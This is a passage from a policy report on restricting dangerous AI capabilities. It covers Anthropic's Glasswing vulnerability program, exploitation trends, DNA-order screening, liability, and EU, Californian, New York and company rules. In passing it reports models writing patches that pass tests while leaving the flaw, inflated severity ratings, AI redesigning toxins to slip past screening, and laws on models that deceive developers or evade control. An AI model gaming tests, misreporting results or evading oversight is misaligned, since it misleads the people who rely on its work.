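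The security company VulnCheck counts fewer fixes than Anthropic does. Its researcher Patrick Garrity found 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that VulnCheck counts entries with the status "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic's figure of 629 includes every reported flaw for which a maintainer has released a patch. Cornelißen adds that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and that neither count includes the fixes that partners such as Microsoft make to their own products.

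Those partners seem to have done much better. By late May they had together found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Companies like these benefit most from a head start because they have paid staff and control their own code, so they could already patch quickly. Some volunteer maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to write patches.

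Delay also wasted some of the effort. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that 18 flaws had been patched before Anthropic reported them. Claude also exaggerated the danger, rating 91.5% of the flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Overstated ratings make it harder for volunteers to decide what to fix first.

AI cannot yet be trusted to patch software flaws by itself. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious flaws under various conditions. Few of the patches closed every known route of attack without damaging the program. The models often blocked only some routes, or added code that passed the tests but left the underlying problem. Patching therefore still requires skilled people, and their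 number does not grow when a new model comes out.

### Attacks on published flaws

By mid-November 2026, people had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the share attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, or 1,363 flaws. Because the total has doubled, a steady share means about twice as many exploited flaws. Google counts far fewer cases but also reports an increase. It found 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited from January to August 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, which is an annual rate about two thirds higher.

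Attackers are also getting faster. The median time from a flaw's publication to its first exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. One reason is that a patch shows attackers where the flaw was. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google's researchers think hackers may find it easier to have AI compare the old and new versions of a program than to search for unknown flaws. After an AI agent discovered a flaw in software made by BeyondTrust, one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its publication, and five more groups were doing so within a week.

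Patching therefore protects only those who install patches before attackers can use them. In June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies as little as three days to fix the most dangerous flaws. Schools, hospitals and small businesses have no such deadline, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that many of them lack the capacity to defend themselves.

An emergency in October tested defenders' ability to respond. On 21 October, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released urgent fixes for two critical flaws, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits using OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*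 (2026). Five days after the fixes were released, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK had found no reports of mass exploitation.

The PHP case is encouraging for supporters of resilience because the defences held, though with some disruption. It also shows that one company can achieve only so much by holding back its model, since researchers found these flaws using other companies' models.

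### What the delay was worth

None of these figures measures what the restriction of Mythos Preview achieved, because nobody knows how many attacks there would have been if Anthropic had released it to everyone in April. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. Garrity takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But the number would also be low if the restriction kept attackers from finding the flaws first, or if they had enough other flaws to use.

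The national totals don't help either. They cover all software for the whole year, and most of the AI-assisted searching for flaws was unrelated to Glasswing. Flaws found through Glasswing make up about 0.5% of those published in 2026.

Anthropic cites an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, or some $87 billion in nine weeks. Anthropic's pledges came to $104 million. Roughly, the restriction would have prevented losses equal to that sum if it had stopped the cost of cybercrime from rising by just over 0.1% for nine weeks. This calculation leaves out what honest users lost by waiting, and it assumes that the restriction prevented attacks instead of only postponing them. An attack is prevented only if somebody patches the flaw, and installs the patch, before the attacker gets an equally good model.

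Kapoor and Narayanan expect defenders to benefit most in the long run. Their example is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks it. Fuzzers have long been free to download and better than people at finding certain flaws, yet they became mainly a defensive tool, partly because defenders have fuller access to the systems they test. They also concede that the early years of internet attacks were painful, with 15-year-olds able to bring down leading websites. Temporary restrictions are meant for early periods like this.

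### How long a restriction can last

One company's restriction loses most of its effect once someone else offers the same capability without safeguards. The most likely source is an open-weight model, since users can remove its safeguards. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best models, and in May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan similarly put the gap at a few months at most.

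The gap should be longer for an unusually strong model. If other developers' best models followed Epoch AI's trend, they would match Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting flaws in about November 2026, seven months after its announcement. Open-weight models three months behind them would do so in about February 2027. Given the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate, that date could fall anywhere from October 2026 to August 2027, and a lag in general ability may not hold for hacking. Still, restricting an exceptional model might give defenders most of a year, compared with about three months for an ordinary release.

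Falling prices then spread the skill more widely. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of answering a PhD-level science question with 75% accuracy fell from about 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. If the cost of research on breaking codes fell at the average rate of 13-fold a year, the $100,000 attack on HAWK would cost about $7,700 after one year and $600 after two. By the time a one-year restriction ends, hobbyists as well as governments may therefore be able to afford such attacks.

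How quickly others catch up depends partly on distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, according to an unnamed US official cited in a November Reuters report. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

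The answer matters for restrictions because distilling a model requires being able to query it. If the US official is right, limiting a model to a small group of partners would slow imitators as well as misusers, and the lag measured for openly sold models would understate how long a restriction delays imitation. If Chinese developers rely mostly on their own research, a restricted release would delay them very little.

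### Screening DNA orders

In biology, the main later defence is screening orders for synthetic DNA. Before shipping, a supplier compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous viruses and toxins, and checks who the customer is. This suits genome design programs especially well, because somebody still has to turn their output into DNA.

Screening of DNA orders is widespread but incomplete. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, screen orders voluntarily, and the group has long estimated that they hold about 80% of the world market. A 2024 US framework applied only to buyers with federal research funding. Some laboratories can also print short pieces of DNA on their own machines instead of ordering them.

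Screening can fail even when suppliers do it. In a test that became public in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. AI can also help people evade screening by redesigning a toxin so that its sequence looks unfamiliar while its function may survive. Wittmann and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Science* and worked with the makers of screening software on a patch. After the patch, the software caught on average about 97% of the redesigned proteins most likely to work.

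That repair took months of cooperation, but it resembles the way software companies handle a flaw. However, a software patch makes each computer that receives it safer, even if others remain unpatched, so patching half of them does about half the good. If nine in ten DNA suppliers screened orders perfectly, a determined buyer could still go to the tenth. Screening prevents much of the harm only once nearly every supplier does it well, which is difficult without a legal requirement in many countries.

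Extra time also helps defenders less in biology than in software. Mozilla patched hundreds of flaws in nine weeks, but a vaccine can't be developed and distributed that quickly. Besides controls on materials, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest asking trusted experts to try to get around existing defences. They explain that governments have been slow to put such measures in place because resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while the president alone can issue an order to a few AI companies. A plan that relies on later defences should therefore count only those that already exist. DNA screening in its present form doesn't justify releasing a tool that would give a trained biologist substantial uplift.

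### Suing when a criminal did the harm

Courts sometimes make a company pay for harm that a criminal carried out. In 2017 hackers broke into the systems of Equifax, a credit-reporting company, through a flaw that could have been patched about two months earlier. They took data on about 147 million people, and in 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million. This kind of liability supports resilience by giving whoever runs a system a reason to install patches.

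Equifax was responsible for the data it lost, but a model's developer is further removed from a crime committed with the model. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), victims' relatives argued that Twitter, Google and Facebook had aided a terrorist attack by failing to keep Islamic State off their services. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim, largely because the companies had treated the terrorists like any other users. A developer that sells the same chatbot to everyone could make a similar defence.

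The case concerned a law against aiding terrorism and does not settle negligence claims. Under negligence law, a criminal's act doesn't always excuse a company whose carelessness made that crime more likely. Plaintiffs would have to show that the developer could foresee the misuse, and the best evidence would often be the developer's own safety tests. Liability alone could therefore tempt developers to test less, unless another rule requires testing. Plaintiffs would also have to prove that the criminal used the model. Records on the developer's servers might show this, but someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no records there.

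The harm may also be too large for the responsible company to pay for, which is Shavell's judgment-proof problem. The largest AI companies could pay a settlement like Equifax's many times over, but no company could compensate the victims of a pandemic. American law deals with a similar problem in nuclear power by requiring reactor operators to buy insurance and to contribute to a shared fund after an accident. The two together provide more than $10 billion, and the law limits what operators owe beyond that. A comparable arrangement for AI would help victims of moderately large disasters, but the insurance would be hard to price because there is no record of AI catastrophes.

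Liability is thus a good substitute for early controls on most narrow tools and ordinary chatbots, whose harms are limited and often traceable, but not on a program that could help someone kill thousands of people.

### What restrictions cost

Supporters of later defences are right that restrictions have drawbacks, and Glasswing provides some evidence of them. The most direct drawback is that excluded defenders went without help. In the first three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool for businesses, its customers used a generally available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. That was about 700 a week, far more than open-source maintainers patched using Mythos Preview's reports. The comparison favours Claude Security because its customers were repairing their own code, but it shows how much defenders can do when any business can buy the tool.

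The choice of partners favoured large firms. None of the launch partners was a university, hospital or school. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), a think tank's case for urgent government action on AI hacking, describes access as limited to "a few major technology companies". Two of the partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so they could study the new threats before most of their competitors. The Linux Foundation's inclusion and the donations to open-source groups only partly offset this.

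Researchers lost some ability to check Anthropic's claims. ExploitBench, which tests how well models exploit flaws, has published full records of its runs for other models. Epoch AI found none for the version of Mythos Preview that partners used, so it had to rely on the summary scores. The confusion with GPT-5.5 arose partly because some outsiders had tested only the earlier version. When few people can examine a model, it is harder to tell whether the restrictions on it are still necessary.

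The cost of complying with a legal restriction is harder to estimate, and the nearest good evidence comes from privacy law. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites when the European Union began enforcing its data protection rules in 2018. Within a week, websites cut the number of outside technology suppliers they used for European visitors by 15%. They were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, notably those owned by Google and Facebook, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

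A rule for AI could have a similar effect, particularly if every developer had to meet it regardless of what its system can do. Exempting systems that add little to what people can already do would spare most small developers. For the remaining systems, letting people apply for access is less of a burden than banning release completely, provided that a hospital's security officer or a university researcher can get a decision within days.

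## Where laws and company policies now draw the line

Few of the rules in force at the end of 2026 depend on autonomy. Most laws apply to models trained with large amounts of computing power or to companies above a certain size, while the leading AI companies' own policies apply to models with particular dangerous capabilities. A narrow program from a small developer can therefore fall outside nearly all of these rules, however dangerous it is.

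### Research under the EU AI Act

The *EU AI Act* (2024) has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any system or model before its developer puts it on the market or into service. The second exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, meaning outside a laboratory or simulation.

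A recital, or explanatory note, in the EU's Act also limits these exemptions. A system built for several purposes stays under the Act even when scientists use it for research. A general chatbot in a university laboratory is therefore covered, while a molecule-design program there is exempt as long as it serves only science. If the university sold that program to drug companies, the program would lose its exemption but face few duties. The Act's heaviest duties fall on general models and on sensitive uses such as hiring and law enforcement. The EU has postponed the duties for the sensitive uses until at least December 2027. The European Commission cites an early estimate that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

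The EU AI Act does not expressly mention a company's internal use of an unreleased model. Pistillo (2025) argues in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that the Act covers much of this use anyway. The Act applies to anyone who puts a system into service, which it defines to include supplying a system for one's "own use in the Union". The best counterargument is that for general-purpose models, unlike systems, the Act refers only to placing them on the market. But a recital treats a model as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service, which a company does when it gives its staff a coding agent built on the model.

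Pistillo interprets the exemption for science using EU chemicals law, which also treats scientific research more lightly than product development. Under that law, scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product development includes scaling up a factory process. By analogy, training a small model to study how models deceive people would be scientific research. Using a model to speed up work on the next commercial model would be product development, which loses its exemption once the company uses the model internally. Pistillo calls the question open, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle it.

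### When duties on general models begin

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules for models to general-purpose ones with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced models, whose failures or misuse could affect public health, safety or society as a whole. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models, including by trying to provoke harmful behavior, and to assess and reduce the risks. Developers must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and tampering.

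These duties start early in a model's development. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat the large pre-training run as the start of a model's life, and developers must assess its risks continuously from then on. Before the run starts, they should also estimate the computing power they will need. If the total will exceed the Act's threshold, they have two weeks to notify the Commission, so officials can learn of a model before it exists. This research-stage control is light because the developer needs no permission to continue.

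The Act imposes duties that begin with training but exempts everything before market release, and it is unclear how the two fit together. The most natural reading is that the duties cover the development of models that eventually reach the market, but not of those that a developer abandons or keeps purely for experiments. On that reading, the Act might not cover a model like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never intended to release that model. Yicai (2026) reported that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post.

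Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had stronger powers to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

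Under the Act, the European Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, and the criteria include the model's level of autonomy and its access to tools. In its answers to common questions about agents, the Commission writes that these factors "can be decisive". Autonomy can therefore bring a model under the strictest rules, but a model without it can still be covered. A developer also cannot avoid the classification by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission regards a model with safeguards as still posing the risk that they address. By the same logic, a company that withheld tools from a very capable chatbot would probably still have to assess what the chatbot could do with them.

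The criteria also mention models that work with biological sequences, but the Commission can designate only general-purpose models. Its guidelines normally require such a model to have used more than 10²³ operations in training and to generate language, or images or video from text. They list weather models and chess programs as examples that don't qualify, however much computing power they used. A program that only designs genomes or other molecules would be excluded for the same reason.

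Another gap is that people who turn a model into an agent by adding a scaffold take on none of the Act's duties for model developers. Someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on those duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and a scaffold uses no training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents this high threshold as a way to spare most people who adapt models. Other parts of the Act may still apply to the finished system.

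### What a compute threshold measures

The EU presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic steps of arithmetic. A common estimate for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly below the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it needs 1.2 × 10²⁵ and exceeds it.

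Training compute is a convenient trigger because a developer knows it in advance, but legislators understood that it is only an approximation. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page says that the threshold should change with the technology and that officials should supplement it with capability tests. The threshold counts only compute used before deployment, including compute used to generate synthetic training data and fine-tune the model.

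Critics such as Osogami object that counting only training compute misses the reasoning a model does after training. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Shortly after the governor vetoed it in September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before answering and does better on many tasks when it has more time to reason. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly used too little training compute to be covered by the bill.

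Adding the computation used to run a model to the total would not solve this. Processing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so if the 100-billion-parameter model spends 100 million tokens on a cyberattack, it uses about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. That computation may determine whether the attack succeeds, but it would add only about two millionths to the model's training compute.

Even training compute is hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a company should count a training run twice if it fails and restarts, and what to do about a model that keeps learning while people use it. If states answer differently, the same model could be covered in one and exempt in another. A fixed threshold also covers a growing number of ordinary models as computing gets cheaper.

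A law triggered by dangerous capabilities could avoid these problems, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that it would give developers a reason not to look for such capabilities, since finding one would bring them under the law. A compute threshold doesn't create that incentive. It works best when it decides who has to run tests and the test results determine which safeguards are necessary.

### California and New York

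California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from "internal use of" their models, as Pistillo quotes the law. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from that use. But the law sets no security standard for unreleased models, and developers don't need permission at any stage.

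SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must come about in one of three ways:

- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
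- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The first of these does not require autonomy, but the second does. A chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent can pose a catastrophic risk under the law even though a person does all the work. If a person directs a cyberattack step by step with a chatbot's help, the attack does not count under the second item, whatever the damage. One reason to treat the two differently is that hacking skills also help defenders, whereas a recipe for a nerve agent has almost no innocent use. A weaker reason is that computer misuse laws already punish human hackers, since the law also punishes people who make weapons.

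Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include a catastrophe of the kind just described, and any death or injury caused by stolen weights or by loss of control over a model. If an agent broke into another company's computers and nobody was hurt, the developer might not have to report it unless the agent had deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A reporting threshold based on deaths and injuries can therefore leave regulators without the early warnings that would be most useful to them.

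New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set its harm threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and covered harm from a developer's own use or storage of a model as well as from its release. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that bring it close to California's SB 53. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates a state office to oversee them. Like SB 53, it affects internal use mainly through plans and reports.

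### The White House accord

Federal policy relies on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord also covers AI that is not superhuman. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that an executive order issued that day directed federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", without changing the legal definition.

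Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies have to choose auditors before they know what the audits must cover.

The commitments bind companies as organisations, so auditors could look at how a company handles a model it never releases. That would fill part of the gap left by rules that start at release. But a company can withdraw from the commitments, and they don't apply to laboratories that never signed.

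### Proposals in Washington and Sacramento

Members of Congress had proposed three major bills on advanced AI by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would intervene most in development, by placing government evaluators inside companies and letting the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, by which time agents could be far more capable.

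The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This rule suits AI agents but would hardly affect a molecule-design program, because someone who uses the program to design a poison gets the result they intended.

Anthropic gave lawmakers its own draft bill in October. It would let the government block a release that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI system beyond human control. The casualty and damage thresholds match California's, but a regulator would have to show that the danger was imminent, which may be difficult when a person must still act on the system's output.

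Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes and would let the government block certain releases, subject to challenge in federal court. The negotiators had not published any text by mid-September.

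Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to act much earlier. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. *Reason* argued in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published model legislation called the *AI Threat Prevention Act* on 4 December. It would require independent testing before anyone uses or deploys certain dangerous systems, and ban the most dangerous ones.

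According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), California legislators introduced two bills that would apply to AI research. AB 1 would require developers to assess and address severe threats before using a model internally or releasing it. State-assigned evaluators would check large developers, and an emergency agency could order a company to suspend a model's training. SB 27 would let the same agency limit the computing power that companies devote to frontier research and delay the internal use of models that automate such research.

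| Proposal | Status in December 2026 | Earliest stage clearly covered | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Not law | Release | Block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Not law | Release | Refuse approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Development | Limit the growth of capabilities |
| Senate negotiators' bill | No text published by mid-September | Release | Block certain models |
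| Anthropic's draft | Presented to lawmakers | Release | Block a release that poses an imminent threat |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in September | Development | Ban |
| AI Threat Prevention Act | Model text from an advocacy group | Use | Ban |
| California AB 1 | Just introduced | Training | Suspend training, use or release |
| California SB 27 | Just introduced | Research | Limit computing power for research |

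Any bill pending in Congress lapses when a new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Casar has named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, as a priority. Two federal proposals threaten the Californian bills. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft, would override state laws on model development for three years, and the Senate negotiators' bill would also override state AI laws. The three proposals that Transformer compares would leave stronger state laws in place.

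### What companies require of themselves

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closest to a rule that sets different capability thresholds for development and release. It covers biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and defines two capability levels for each. A "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases the model. A "Critical" capability could open entirely new routes, so OpenAI must have safeguards during development too. The framework commits OpenAI to halting development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

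Some of OpenAI's definitions of a Critical model include autonomy, and others don't. In cybersecurity, a model can be Critical if it finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human intervention. In biology, a model can be Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, even if the expert does all the laboratory work. OpenAI's rules could therefore require safeguards during the development of a chatbot with no tools.

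OpenAI rated both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. In the AI Security Institute's view, its own test results support that rating. OpenAI still released both models, the second in mid-November 2026. In practice, a Critical rating has required OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards, and OpenAI itself decides whether they are good enough. The 2025 framework also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, so competition could weaken the policy when it is most needed.

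Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also links safeguards to capabilities. In May 2025 the company applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It made the model's weights harder to steal and added filters against weapons-related requests. This precaution did not depend on autonomy either, but the policy's threshold for AI research does. In the 2025 version, as quoted by Pistillo, that threshold is whether a model can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher".

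The two policies differed most in what they promised about training. Anthropic had originally pledged not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the unconditional form of that pledge and put more weight on publishing regular risk reports, such as the one METR reviewed in October. Outsiders can criticise such a report but cannot make the company stop training. Both policies leave the developer to decide whether its safeguards are adequate, and a law could give that decision to someone else.

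| Rule in force or adopted | Earliest stage it reaches | Trigger | Role of autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Start of pre-training | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation | One criterion for designation |
| California SB 53 | Internal use | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties also require $500 million in revenue | Needed for cyberattacks, not for weapons |
| New York RAISE Act | Internal use | Close to California's | Close to California's |
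| White House accord | A company's internal controls | A company's signature | None |
| OpenAI's framework | Development, if Critical | Tested capability | Part of some thresholds |
| Anthropic's policy | Development, for security of the weights | Tested capability | Part of some thresholds |

### Regulating large developers, and the small laboratory

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models or uses. Their sample text covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research into broadly capable AI. The proposal doesn't settle what covered companies must do. They might have to disclose their riskiest activities, or go further and appoint a chief risk officer and independent auditors.

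They compare AI developers to banks, which regulators supervise as institutions because a failure in a bank's own procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Regulators can instead approve medicines one at a time, since a medicine does not become riskier after it leaves the factory. Like a bank, an AI company can endanger people through its own failures, such as guarding a valuable training method badly or letting a flawed model help build the next one. Rules about individual models would miss such failures, especially when several models are dangerous only in combination.

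Supervising the company also avoids some arguments over definitions. If a developer reported regularly on any major new capability it had found, nobody would have to decide whether an updated model counts as new. A spending threshold of $1 billion would also spare start-ups the compliance costs that tend to favour large firms. Companies might try to stay under the threshold by splitting their spending among subsidiaries, but courts and banking regulators already have ways to treat connected firms as one.

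For systems without autonomy, that last advantage is also the proposal's main weakness. Suppose a laboratory with 12 staff and a budget of $5 million builds a program that designs highly toxic molecules. Its budget is one two-hundredth of the threshold, and its research would not qualify in any case because the program cannot perform a wide range of intellectual tasks. The laboratory would have no duty to tell anyone about the program, test it or protect it from theft. If a covered company bought the laboratory, the program could come under supervision even though it had become no more dangerous.

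Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge much of this. They set narrow systems aside and accept that their approach may miss dangerous models well behind the frontier, a problem for which they "do not have any very good answer". They suggest that a separate set of rules could cover the firms building such models if there were only a few. If many people had the models, Ball and Ramakrishnan would favor investing heavily in resilience. They doubt that limits on possessing the models would work without close international cooperation.

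A rule based on subject matter would cover the small laboratory more directly, and the United States briefly had one. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on the training and security of general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, regardless of autonomy. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

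Even that threshold would have missed the program in this example, which learns from chemical structures and needs comparatively little computing power. A rule for such programs would have to be based on what they can design and how much that adds to what is already available. Until such a rule exists, the laboratory is mainly subject to laws that depend on what it knows or does. For instance, knowingly helping someone make a chemical weapon is a federal crime, but that law does not require a laboratory to secure its program against theft by a stranger.
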